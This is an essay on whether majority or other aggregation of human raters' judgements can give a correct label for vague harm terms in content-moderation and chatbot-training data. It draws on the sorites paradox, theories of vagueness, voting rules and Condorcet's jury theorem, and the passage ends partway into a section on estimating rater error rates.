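# Can aggregating raters' judgements fix a determinate label for vague harm terms?

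## Vague harm terms, borderline cases and the collective label

Software that screens online comments learns what to block from examples labelled by people, and companies use similar material to shape the language models behind chatbots. Typically, several people, called raters or annotators, judge whether each text is "harmful", "toxic" or "hateful". They often disagree. The project team then combines their answers into one label and treats it as the truth about the text, so the team counts a program that gives the other answer as wrong. But words like "harmful" have no evident sharp boundary, and some disagreements persist among careful, fluent and fully informed people. Whether a combined label can be correct in those cases is a question for the philosophy of language and the theory of voting as much as for computer science.

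Dataset creators usually combine raters' answers by counting them. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, lists 48 that take a simple majority and 27 that bring in more raters from outside the original group. Eight settle disagreements in meetings, nine discard the disputed texts, and a few apply the label once the votes for it pass some other threshold. According to the survey, majority voting assumes that a true label is obtainable and worth having, and that agreement among raters reflects it.

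People who run such projects do not always believe the assumptions. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams. Several thought some of their texts were genuinely ambiguous but still gave each a single label, because the next stage of the work needed one. Harvey and her co-authors add that even full agreement would not prove a label right, since raters can all misread a concept in the same way.

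### Vagueness and the sorites paradox

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, philosophers largely agree that having borderline cases is what makes a term vague. In a borderline case, the term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the other relevant facts are known. A man 180 cm tall is the stock example for "tall", and measuring him again will not settle whether he is tall. The encyclopedia distinguishes such absolute borderline cases from relative ones, which a better test would settle. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, then try a finer method if she is still in doubt. Her son is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the question.

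Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives a simple account of how such words work. "Tall" means roughly "having a height above *t*", where the language does not specify *t*, whereas "taller than 173 cm" does. Different speakers put *t* in different places, and the same speaker may move it from one day to the next. A rater's threshold is the point on a scale at which that rater starts to apply a term.

"Harmful" fits this picture if we hold enough other facts fixed. Imagine a series of blunt chatbot replies, ordered by how long each one upsets its reader. The first upsets its reader for one minute, the second for two, and so on up to 10,000 minutes, about a week. All other facts are the same in every case, and everyone knows this. Five careful raters go through the series. The first starts to say "harmful" at 10 minutes, the second at 30, the third at 60, the fourth at 240 (four hours) and the fifth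 at 1,440 (a full day). They agree that being upset counts as harm if it lasts long enough, and that longer is worse. Two of them say "harmful" at 59 minutes, and three do at 60. The majority label therefore changes between 59 and 60 minutes because the third rater's label changes there.

A line at that spot looks arbitrary, and the sorites paradox explains why any other line would too. Its name comes from the Greek for "heap", and it is traditionally attributed to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived around 400 BC. Applied to the replies, the paradox runs as follows.

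1. A reply that upsets its reader for one minute is not harmful.
2. If a reply that upsets its reader for *n* minutes is not harmful, then neither is one that does so for *n* + 1 minutes.
3. Therefore a reply that upsets its reader for 10,000 minutes is not harmful.

The first premise seems plainly true, and the conclusion seems plainly false to all five raters. The reasoning is valid because it just applies the second premise 9,999 times, so we have to reject that premise. In classical logic, denying it means accepting that for some *n* the reply at *n* minutes is not harmful and the reply at *n* + 1 minutes is. Nothing in the way people use the word seems to pick out such an *n*, though philosophers disagree about whether one exists anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* specifies that an argument of this kind needs a series of values ordered along a dimension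 that determines whether the term applies. Minutes of upset are such a dimension here only because the example fixes everything else. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, describes how philosophers use sorites arguments to show that a term has borderline cases.

Mark Sainsbury's inaugural lecture, *Concepts Without Boundaries* (1990), gives a reason not to equate the borderline replies with those on which the raters split, from 10 minutes to 1,439. Sainsbury invented a word, "child*", that applies to anyone who has had fewer than a million heartbeats, does not apply to anyone who has had more than 1,000,050, and is borderline in between. A single heartbeat therefore takes a person into the borderline group, which is not how the ordinary word "child" works. Sainsbury concluded that a vague concept has no sharp boundary anywhere, not even around its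 borderline cases. A zone that begins at exactly 10 minutes and ends at exactly 1,439 resembles "child*" in having sharp boundaries. The zone also depends on which raters were chosen. Adding a sixth rater whose threshold is eight minutes would extend it by two minutes, even though neither the replies nor the English language had changed.

### Other reasons why raters disagree

A split vote is at most a sign of a borderline case, because raters also split over texts that are not borderline. Four other causes of splits matter, and each produces a different result when someone asks the raters again.

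The simplest cause of disagreement is careless error. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a tweet reading "In a singular voice, art across the world.." that a rater had marked as offensive. The rater would probably answer differently if shown the tweet again. Such slips and misunderstandings can make up a good part of the apparent disagreement. The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, at first gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences, corrected errors and set aside answers that they accepted as equally right, after which agreement was at least 72% for every question.

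Raters can also disagree because they lack facts. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes a post containing a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Two raters who guess differently about the writer will label the post differently, but they will agree once they learn who the writer is. Raters of the series of blunt replies already have all the relevant facts, so more information would not resolve their disagreement.

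Ambiguity, like vagueness, can leave raters disagreeing even when they know all the facts, which makes the two easier to confuse. For example, a man might sigh and look wounded whenever his colleagues decline to cover his shifts, without knowing that he does it or that it works. In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, Justin D'Ambrosio contrasts two definitions of "manipulation", one that requires intent and one that does not. They agree on most ordinary cases but differ on cases like this one. Two raters who hold different definitions will disagree about whether the man is manipulating his colleagues while agreeing on every fact about him. The ambiguity shows up when the word is split into two questions, whether he influences his colleagues on purpose and whether he pressures them at all, because the raters agree on the answer to each. Splitting the word does not resolve the disagreement over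 the reply at 60 minutes, because the raters already share a sense of "harmful" and differ over how much is enough.

D'Ambrosio hesitates to call his example ambiguity in the linguist's strict sense, but he is more confident that it is not ordinary vagueness, since the definitions differ over a required feature rather than an amount on a scale. Égré counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the rival precise readings are very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas those of "bat" are far apart. The classification matters less than the fact that one word can be both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that even after a reader settles on emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a given case qualifies.

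The last cause is moral disagreement about what matters. Suppose a chatbot tells a man, accurately, that the remedy he has been selling to his neighbours is worthless, and he is miserable for a week. One rater holds that distress at learning the truth is not harm, while another holds that all distress counts. More information or more precise terms will not resolve their disagreement, because each thinks the other is mistaken about what people owe one another. They also disagree as much about 10,000 minutes of distress as about 60. Disagreement that comes only from vagueness fades towards the ends of the scale, and the raters can usually grant that the other's line is no worse than their own.

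In practice, differences in threshold are hard to separate from differences in values. A rater whose threshold for "harmful" is a full day may simply use the word strictly, or may believe that adults should have thicker skins. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in written safety policies, where clarifying an unclear phrase often means making a moral choice. The example avoids this difficulty only by stipulating that its five raters have different thresholds but the same values.

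Published classifications of rater disagreement have no clear category for vagueness. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish failures in carrying out the task, unclear policy wording and differences in values, and criticise majority voting for treating all three alike. Harvey and colleagues have five categories: error, ambiguous instructions, insufficient information in the text, subjectivity, and the wrong sort of rater. Sandri and colleagues sorted 1,518 tweets on which five raters had split three to two over offensiveness. They attributed 2 of the splits to sloppy work, 218 to missing information, 302 to ambiguity and 996 to subjectivity. The last group includes cases in which raters differ in their sensitivity to threats, such as the tweet "U r going to jail", and a difference in sensitivity may just be a difference in threshold. So the 996 probably include many borderline cases in the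 philosopher's sense, along with political and moral disagreements, but the count doesn't show how many. The sorting also required judgement, and a second linguist who repeated it on 200 tweets reached only moderate agreement with the first.

There is some direct evidence that people weigh the same material but draw the line in different places. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three raters had each labelled every post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza and colleagues took the posts on which raters disagreed only between "hate speech" and "offensive", and compared the words marked by raters who chose different labels. In 58.2% of these pairs, more than half of the words marked by either rater were marked by both, and some pairs had marked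 exactly the same words. Inattentive reading does not easily explain this overlap. The overlap does not reveal whether the raters differed in their thresholds or in their values, and with three raters per post, Muhumuza and colleagues do not claim that it can.

### Rules for combining judgements

An aggregation rule turns many individual judgements into one collective judgement. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) defines several such rules for any number of points of view, and three of them apply directly to raters.

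Under majority rule, a sentence such as "this reply is harmful" is accepted if more than half of the raters accept it. A supermajority rule requires at least some higher share, set in advance, such as four fifths, and a unanimity rule requires every rater. These last two rules leave a text with no label when neither "harmful" nor "not harmful" reaches the quota, so a team that must act on every text also needs a default. The mean score averages numerical ratings instead of counting verdicts. If raters can give only 1 for "harmful" or 0 for "not harmful", the mean is the share of raters who said "harmful". Engineers call this share a soft label when a team stores it in place of a single answer.

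For the five raters the rules give the following results.

| Minutes of upset | Raters saying "harmful" | Majority | Supermajority (four of five) | Unanimity | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0 | not harmful | not harmful | not harmful | 0 |
| 10–29 | 1 | not harmful | not harmful | no label | 0.2 |
| 30–59 | 2 | not harmful | no label | no label | 0.4 |
| 60–239 | 3 | harmful | no label | no label | 0.6 |
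| 240–1,439 | 4 | harmful | harmful | no label | 0.8 |
| 1,440 and over | 5 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 1 |

Every column has jumps. Unanimity has none at 60 minutes but has two others, at 10 and 1,440 minutes, much as "child*" has two edges where an ordinary sharp word has one. The mean score changes in five smaller steps.

With a finer scale, the mean can also contradict the majority. Suppose five raters score the reply at 45 minutes from 0 to 10, where anything above 5 means "harmful", and their scores are 10, 9, 4, 3 and 1. Three of them think it is not harmful, but the mean is 5.4 because the other two object strongly. Choosing between the rules therefore partly means deciding whether strength of feeling should count.

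The same choices arise in training language models. Raters pick the better or less harmful of two outputs from a model, and their recorded judgements are called preference data. Developers use this data to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a score. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher.

### Three meanings of "the majority label is correct"

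Suppose the project team reports that the majority label for the 60-minute reply, "harmful", is correct. The claim could mean any of three things.

On the evidence view, there is a fact, independent of the vote, about whether the reply is harmful, and the majority is a good indicator of it. A label is correct if it matches that fact. The majority can therefore be wrong, just as most guesses about the weight of an ox can be too high. The argument for counting votes is that it goes wrong less often than the alternatives. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which treats raters as voters, connects labelling with epistemic voting, where one assumes there is a true answer and designs the voting rule to recover it.

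On the constitution view, a label is correct because it agrees with the judgements of the relevant community, somewhat as "dog" refers to dogs because of how English speakers use the word. There is a fact about whether the 60-minute reply is harmful, but it does not exist independently of those judgements. Five raters are not the whole community, so their vote can still mislead, as a small opinion poll can. But the whole community cannot be mistaken if it judges the reply harmful under whatever conditions the view lays down.

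On the decision view, voting is a way to adopt a rule for some purpose, such as choosing which replies to hide from children, and the vote neither reports nor creates a fact about harm. Calling the label correct means that it follows from a rule that the right people adopted in the right way. Such a rule can be foolish or unfair but not false. Sainsbury allowed for this when he remarked that people can set a sharp boundary for "child" by convention, although the concept does not supply one. A precisification is a way of making a vague term sharp that respects its clear cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on vagueness, people judge precisifications by their simplicity, fruitfulness and fit with existing usage, not by their truth.

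The three views differ on what it means when two panels disagree. Suppose the team recruits five new raters, as careful as the first five, whose majority switches to "harmful" at 90 minutes instead of 60. The two panels give opposite labels to every reply from 60 to 89 minutes. On the evidence view, one of the panels is wrong about each of those replies, and the team should look for better raters or more of them. On the constitution view, either one panel is a poor sample of the community, or the panels come from two communities and each is correct for its own. On the decision view, neither panel is wrong. They have adopted different rules, and the team needs to pick one only if it runs a single product. Only the first two views imply a determinate label, meaning one that is correct as a matter of fact and not merely assigned.

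The closest published parallel to this division is in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026), which discusses the use of human feedback in training language models. Coyne finds three reasons in the literature for a developer to heed raters. They extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, they supply evidence, or they have some authority to settle the matter as representatives of the public. The first and third reasons fit the decision view best and differ over who decides. On the second, raters may supply evidence about a fact or about what their community believes, and someone who holds the constitution view wants evidence about what the community believes.

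Coyne shows that developers have differed over whose standards to use. An OpenAI team wrote in 2022 that it was aligning its model "to our preferences", meaning the researchers' own, while an Anthropic team that year let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The OpenAI team also instructed raters to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a rater reading this cannot tell whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the standards of the community. Three raters who vote "harmful" at 60 minutes may therefore each be applying a different standard.

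## What theories of vagueness say about a split vote

Suppose all five raters apply the ordinary meaning of "harmful" and split three to two over the 60-minute reply only because the word is vague. Whether either label is correct depends on what vagueness is, and philosophers do not agree on that. Most reject the second premise of the sorites argument, that one more minute of upset never makes the difference, but they disagree about why it seems true and about the status of replies in the middle of the series.

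### A boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicists hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On their view, some reply in the series is the last one that is not harmful, the next one is harmful, and nobody can find out which replies these are. They keep classical logic and bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1994) sets out one of Timothy Williamson's arguments for keeping bivalence. "This reply is harmful" is true if and only if the reply is harmful. So if the sentence is not true, the reply is not harmful. By the same reasoning, if "this reply is not harmful" is not true, then it is not the case that the reply is not harmful. It is therefore contradictory to claim that neither sentence is true.

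Williamson explains why nobody can find the boundary, and Domosławski (2022) breaks his explanation into steps in *Shifty Semantics and Slippery Slopes*. The steps below apply that explanation to the raters, using invented numbers.

1. The boundary depends on how people use the word "harmful". Suppose their use puts it at 57 minutes, so that the 60-minute reply is harmful.
2. People could easily have used the word slightly differently. A few of them might have been a little more tolerant of rudeness.
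3. A small difference in use can move the boundary a little, say to 62 minutes.
4. Nobody would notice the move, because nobody can survey all the facts about use or work out a boundary from them.
5. A belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false.
6. The three raters who say "harmful" are right. But if the boundary had been at 62 minutes, they would have said the same thing just as confidently and been wrong. So they do not know that the reply is harmful.

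In the last step, the property that the word expresses changes, as Williamson explains in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*. If people used "bald" a little more strictly, it would express a different property, which he calls being bald*, and "Jack is bald" could then be false even though Jack had exactly as much hair as before. At 10,000 minutes no small change in use would matter, so the raters can know that the longest-lasting reply is harmful. Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, explains the ignorance differently. He holds that a borderline statement is true or false but that nothing in the world makes it so, so inquiry has nothing to find.

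If epistemicists are right, the 60-minute reply has a determinate label, and either two or three of the raters have given it, but only by luck. On this view, the split is not a sign of carelessness, and neither training nor more information about the reply would let anyone know the correct label.

One form of Williamson's explanation relies on people's inability to tell neighbouring cases apart reliably. This may explain why nobody can know that the boundary is at 57 minutes. Wright objected that it does not explain why people are just as unable to rule out 61 minutes, even though the boundary is not there in this example. Domosławski's steps do explain this. The boundary could easily have been at 61, so a belief that it is somewhere else is unsafe.

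A deeper worry is that hesitation over borderline cases does not feel like ignorance. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two kinds of hesitation. People hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because they do not know. They also hesitate to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", but Dorr thinks that someone who knew all the relevant facts would do the same.

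People's confidence about borderline cases also seems not to follow the rules of probability. In *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*, Wright illustrates a point of Stephen Schiffer's with a metal cube that is on the border between red and orange and between warm and hot. If people treated "orange" and "warm" as independent uncertain facts, each with a probability of a half, they should give "orange and warm" a probability of a quarter. Wright suggests, from intuition rather than experiment, that they would be no more reluctant to accept the combined claim than either claim alone.

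Epistemicists can reply that these attitudes are mistaken. A person may feel sure of each minute that it is not the boundary, but someone who bet against all 9,999 possible boundaries would lose one bet. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept that there is a boundary. Others will still find it hard to believe that rough everyday usage could set the boundary at 57 minutes rather than 58.

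### Many admissible boundaries

Supervaluationists, among them Kit Fine in the 1970s and later Rosanna Keefe, hold that many precisifications, or ways of making the word precise, fit how people use "harmful", and that nothing selects one of them. Roberts, in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, explains that an admissible precisification must respect the word's clear cases and must not include one thing while excluding another that clearly fits the word better. In the series of replies, a precisification is a cut-off. Suppose the admissible cut-offs run from 10 to 1,440 minutes. These are the raters' lowest and highest thresholds, used here only for convenience.

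A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every admissible precisification and superfalse if it is false on every one. Standard supervaluationists equate truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity. "The 60-minute reply is harmful" is true on cut-offs from 10 to 60 minutes and false on those from 61 to 1,440, so it is neither true nor false, and the reply has no determinate label. The same is true of the 240-minute reply, which four raters out of five call harmful, because the size of the majority makes no difference. Unanimity is the rule for combining votes that comes closest to supertruth, and List, Egré and Dietrich develop this likeness axiomatically.

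Some claims about borderline replies are still true. For example, if the 60-minute reply is harmful, so is the 90-minute reply, because this holds on every admissible cut-off. A dataset that labels the 60-minute reply "harmful" and the 90-minute reply "not harmful" therefore contains an error, even though neither label is false by itself.

The sorites argument fails because its second premise is false on every cut-off. For the same reason, it is supertrue that some reply is the last one that is not harmful, but this is not supertrue of any particular reply. Critics find it strange that the claim could be true when no particular reply makes it true, and they suspect supervaluationists of asserting a sharp boundary and then denying it. Supervaluationists answer that there would be a sharp boundary only if it were true of some particular reply that it was the last. Keefe concedes that the result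 is counterintuitive but accepts it because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

Supervaluationism also has a drawback in logic, because it has to weaken the principle on which Williamson's argument relied, that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it states. "The reply is harmful or it is not" is true on every cut-off, so if the principle held for each half, one half would have to be true and the gap would disappear. Wright shows that supervaluationists can weaken the principle without contradiction. They can accept that whenever "the reply is harmful" is true, so is "it is true that the reply is harmful", and the other way round, but deny that the two sentences always match when they are not true. At 60 minutes, the first would lack a truth value and the second would be false.

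Roberts prefers to give up truth-value gaps. He points out that the solution to the sorites needs only the claim that superfalse sentences are false, and doesn't depend on how we classify sentences that are neither supertrue nor superfalse. Williamson had argued that supervaluationism without gaps collapses into epistemicism, but Roberts disagrees. The dispute matters for labelling because only the standard version, which keeps the gaps, implies that the 60-minute reply has no correct label.

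Subvaluationists instead count a sentence as true if it is true on at least one admissible precisification, and false if it is false on at least one. The 60-minute reply is then both harmful and not harmful, and all five raters are right. The sorites argument fails because each of its steps is true on some cut-off, but no single cut-off makes them all true.

Many philosophers reject subvaluationism because it accepts contradictions. Its defenders use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and they can point out that their theory mirrors supervaluationism, treating borderline statements as both true and false instead of neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on vagueness, there is no formal reason to prefer either theory, and in experiments people described borderline cases as "both" as readily as "neither". If subvaluationism is right,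 a dataset that allows only one label per text omits a true label for every borderline text.

### Partly true

Degree theorists let truth vary between 0, for completely false, and 1, for completely true. The longer a reply upsets its reader, the truer "this reply is harmful" becomes. Suppose its degree of truth rises at a constant rate from 0 at 10 minutes to 1 at 1,440 minutes. Each extra minute then adds 1/1,430, or about 0.0007. On a standard rule, a conditional's degree of truth is 1 minus any drop in truth from its first part to its second, so each step of the sorites argument in this range is true to a degree of about 0.9993. People accept every step because it is almost completely true, but over 1,430 steps the shortfalls add up to 1, the whole difference between complete truth and complete falsehood.

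This explains the appeal of the paradox better than theories on which one step is plainly false. It also makes a split vote unsurprising, because the raters had to answer yes or no when the accurate answer was "partly", so some chose yes and others chose no.

The share of raters who said "harmful" could be used as the degree of truth, which would be 0.6 for the reply at 60 minutes. The straight line gives the same reply a degree of only 0.035. If the degree rose by equal amounts each time the duration doubled, which is arguably closer to how people experience time, it would be about 0.36. All three scales rank the replies in an acceptable order, and the meaning of "harmful" doesn't seem to determine which is correct. Nicholas Smith and others defend degrees of truth against this kind of objection. Dominic Hyde treats the numbers as a formal device with no commitment to degrees of truth, so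 they could be useful even if none of them is the correct soft label.

Combining the degrees causes a further problem. The usual rules give "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, and "not A" 1 minus the degree of A. If we treat the raters' shares as degrees, "the 30-minute reply is harmful" has a degree of 0.4, and so does "the 60-minute reply is not harmful". The conjunction of the two therefore also gets 0.4, although a reply cannot be harmful if an otherwise identical reply that upsets its reader for twice as long is not. A supervaluationist can call the conjunction plainly false.

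Dorothy Edgington avoids this result by dropping the rule, so that the degree of a compound sentence no longer depends only on the degrees of its parts. Igor Douven and Lieven Decock have proposed that her degrees have the structure of probabilities, in which case an impossible combination gets 0, as it should. This still does not settle which degree the 60-minute reply should have.

### Verdicts that may differ

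Contextualists hold that a vague word applies to different things in different situations. For Stewart Shapiro, a borderline reply is harmful if a speaker judges it harmful and the audience does not object, and speakers in another conversation could correctly judge it not harmful. Diana Raffman's early work describes this shift within one person. People who switch to a new category while going through a series keep using it for as long as they can. The third rater starts to say "harmful" at 60 minutes, but on the way back down the series might keep saying it until 50. Raffman and two psychologists found this pattern in an experiment. No boundary ever seems to lie between two neighbouring replies, because the rater's standard changes whenever the answer does.

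A contextualist can therefore say that the three raters and the two who disagree with them are all correct, each in their own context. The majority label is then hard to interpret, because it combines answers to slightly different questions. Shapiro's account also depends on an audience that could object. Raters who work alone have no such audience, and if the five met, the two might refuse to accept the majority's judgement.

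Jason Stanley objects that grammar can keep the context fixed. In "if that reply is harmful then that one is too, and if that one is then the next is too", the first use of "harmful" fixes the meaning of the rest, and the paradox still seems to arise. Raffman replies that the standard can shift even in such sentences, as in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea". Mark Sainsbury suggests a different test, presenting the steps in what looks like random order so that no pair of neighbours prompts the listener to adjust the standard. A labelling project does something similar when it shuffles its texts. The vagueness remains after shuffling, which suggests that shifts from one case to the next do not fully explain it.

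Raffman's later theory no longer uses context to explain vagueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the sorites, she now holds that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even in one fixed context. For example, a competent speaker going down a series of ballerinas' ages in 2024 could stop saying "old" at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half. Each choice is arbitrary, and other speakers don't have to follow it. On this view, "The 60-minute reply is harmful" is true relative to three of the raters' ways of applying the word and false relative to the other two, and there is no further question about which way is right.

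People do not treat borderline verdicts as they treat other permissible variations, which is a difficulty for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on vagueness contrasts them with spellings. A professor who writes "judgment" is not troubled to learn that "judgement" is also allowed, but someone who learns that a case is borderline usually becomes less confident and starts to hedge. Raffman could answer that this person has learned their stopping place was arbitrary, which is a good reason to stop insisting on it.

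Crispin Wright also makes permissible disagreement central, without making truth relative. In 1994 he called such disagreement "of the very essence of vagueness", because if competent people could never permissibly differ, every case would have a required verdict and the boundary would be sharp. For Wright, a disagreement is permissible if neither opinion was formed in a faulty way. An opinion is at fault if something such as poor light or a misunderstood word contributed to it, could explain a mistake, and would give anyone who knew of it a reason to distrust the opinion. A rater who says that the 10,000-minute reply is harmless must be at fault in this way, but at 60 minutes raters can contradict one another without fault on either side.

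Wright nevertheless rejects truth-value gaps. If the 60-minute reply fell into a gap, both "harmful" and "not harmful" would be mistaken. But nothing has settled a borderline case, and its status must be consistent with either answer. In his later paper, he also declines to assert that the reply must be either harmful or not harmful. He therefore affirms neither that it has a correct label nor that it lacks one.

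This position can look unstable, because someone who admits that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" seems to admit that they do not know it is seaworthy, and should presumably stop believing that it is. Wright replies that this objection assumes nobody can have knowledge in a borderline case, which he thinks no one has established. If people knew that such knowledge was impossible, they would have to regard every verdict on a borderline case as a lapse, but in practice they let others hold such opinions without doubting their competence.

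Wright notes that an epistemicist can accept his account of faultless disagreement and add that one side is right. So even good evidence that careful raters disagree can show only that nobody made an identifiable mistake, not that there is no correct label.

### Adding a "borderline" option

A project team might try to avoid the problem by giving raters a third answer, "borderline". Suppose the third rater now says "not harmful" up to 39 minutes, "borderline" from 40 to 89, and "harmful" from 90. The single line at 60 minutes has become two, much like the edges of Sainsbury's "child*". A sorites argument also works for the new label, because one more minute hardly seems able to make a reply borderline if it wasn't already. "Borderline" has borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Adding a label for the cases around each line would produce five labels with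 four lines between them.

Even agreement on the third label would not remove the difficulty. Wright observes that if people consistently agree that something lies between two concepts, they could introduce a third concept for it. Competent people would then differ over cases at the edges of the third concept.

Supervaluationists seem to need a sharp line between replies that are harmful on every admissible cut-off and those that are harmful on only some. Degree theorists seem to need one between complete truth and a degree just below it. Epistemicists cite these lines to defend their own sharp boundary. Domosławski argues that if usage is too rough to fix one boundary, it is hard to see how it could fix exactly which cut-offs are admissible. Epistemicists can also explain our ignorance of all these boundaries in the same way, by small shifts in use.

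One response is to describe the middle category in words that are themselves vague. Michael Tye does this for a theory with three truth values, and a supervaluationist can say that it is unclear whether a cut-off of nine minutes is admissible. Others question whether higher-order vagueness exists, since people rarely talk about borderline cases of borderline cases. Its defenders reply that people may avoid such phrases only because they are confusing. Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, argues that the usual definition of a vague term, as one with borderline cases and no knowable sharp boundaries, would make higher-order vagueness unavoidable. He rejects the definition because he finds problems with that result.

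Fine changed his mind more radically, arguing in 2020 that no case is borderline by itself and that indeterminacy belongs to a whole range of cases. Someone judging the replies one by one has to suspend judgement somewhere, but no particular reply requires it. If Fine is right, it is a mistake to tag the 60-minute reply "borderline" as though this were a fact about that text alone. Wright's claim that any sincere verdict is permissible leads him to a related conclusion, that "neither" is not the only competent answer for any reply in the series.

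In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, MacFarlane (2019) agrees with epistemicists that theories with gaps or degrees have hidden boundaries too, and concludes that all of these theories are wrong. He starts from the idea that speakers intend their listeners to recognise what they mean. Someone who asks for "the large apples" rarely has an exact size in mind for listeners to recognise, and a threshold that nobody knows would not help them communicate.

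MacFarlane adds that people talk about borderline cases as matters for decision. People who know the size of a middling apple would naturally say "we could count it as large", while "it might be large" would sound odd. "It might be as large" would sound fine if they were comparing the apple with a baseball whose exact size they didn't know. He concludes that vague statements partly express plans for using a word, and that there is no fact about where the threshold lies within the limits people have already accepted. The five raters would then have different plans, which is close to the decision view. The linguistic evidence is less clear than he suggests, however, because the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on vagueness gives "Martha might be a woman and Martha might not be a woman" as a natural comment on a girl who is nearly grown up.

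The table sets out what each theory implies for the 60-minute reply.

| Theory | Is there a correct label? | What the three-to-two split means |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes, but nobody can know which | One side is right by luck and the other is wrong |
| Supervaluationism (standard version) | No | The reply is harmful on some admissible cut-offs and not on others |
| Subvaluationism | Both labels are correct | Each side has stated part of the truth |
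| Degree theories | Neither is completely correct | Raters had to round a partial truth up or down |
| Contextualism | Yes, but only within a context | The raters may be applying different standards, each correctly |
| Raffman's later theory | Only relative to a permissible way of using the word | The raters stopped at different permissible places |
| Wright | He leaves this open | Competent people disagree and neither side need be at fault |
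| MacFarlane | No fact settles it | The raters have different plans for using the word |

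## Majority judgement as evidence of a hidden fact

On the evidence view, each rater may be wrong, but their combined judgements may reveal a fact that none of them could establish alone. That would help an epistemicist, who holds that the 60-minute reply has a correct label but that no rater knows it. The view also draws support from Condorcet's jury theorem.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its modern versions. These are the usual premises for raters choosing between "harmful" and "not harmful".

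1. One of the two labels is correct, and which one it is does not depend on the vote.
2. Each rater has the same probability of choosing the correct label, whichever label that is. This probability, the rater's reliability, is above one half.
3. The votes are independent given the fact. Once we know the correct label, learning how one rater voted tells us nothing more about how another voted.

If all three hold, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows. (The theorem considers odd numbers of raters, to avoid ties.)

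Suppose three raters judge independently and each has a reliability of 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in both cases, so its probability of being right is 0.784. With five such raters, the probability rises to 0.837. These probabilities are lower when the raters are less reliable.

| Reliability of each rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters |
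|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.306 |

If each rater has a 0.5 chance of being right, the majority of a panel of any size is no more likely to be right than a single rater. If that chance falls to 0.45, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right.

Split votes are consistent with the theorem. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time split three to two in 44% of cases. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, considered 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is then right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers disagree with the rest in about 61% of cases. As the panel grows, the minority's share approaches the individual error rate. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research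 in which disagreement persisted as more ratings came in, but the theorem predicts this too, so persistence alone does not count against the evidence view.

A narrow vote is still weak evidence. The figure of 0.837 averages over unanimous, lopsided and close results, but List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, calculates the probability that the majority is right for a particular result. If the majority leads by *m* votes, each rater is right with probability *p*, and the two labels were equally likely beforehand, that probability is *p*^*m* / (*p*^*m* + (1 − *p*)^*m*). When *p* is 0.7, a five-to-nothing vote gives 0.986, while a three-to-two vote gives 0.7, the same as a single rater. List adds that the probability also depends on how common each label is. If only one reply in ten is harmful, a three-to-two vote for "harmful" leaves the probability of harm at about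 0.21, so the majority label is probably wrong even though every premise of the theorem holds.

The formula depends on the margin of votes, not the share. A vote of 507 to 493 is therefore better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, and a team that requires four fifths of its raters to agree needs another reason for that rule. List shows that the margin alone is not enough if raters recognise one label more reliably than the other. Real raters usually do, and some are more accurate than others, so a team that wants to learn as much as possible from its votes has to estimate which mistakes each rater tends to make.

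### Estimating the raters along with the labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both the true labels and each rater's error rates from patient records when nobody has the true answers. Their method starts with a guess at the labels, uses it to estimate each rater's error rates, and then uses those rates to work out which labels are probable. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

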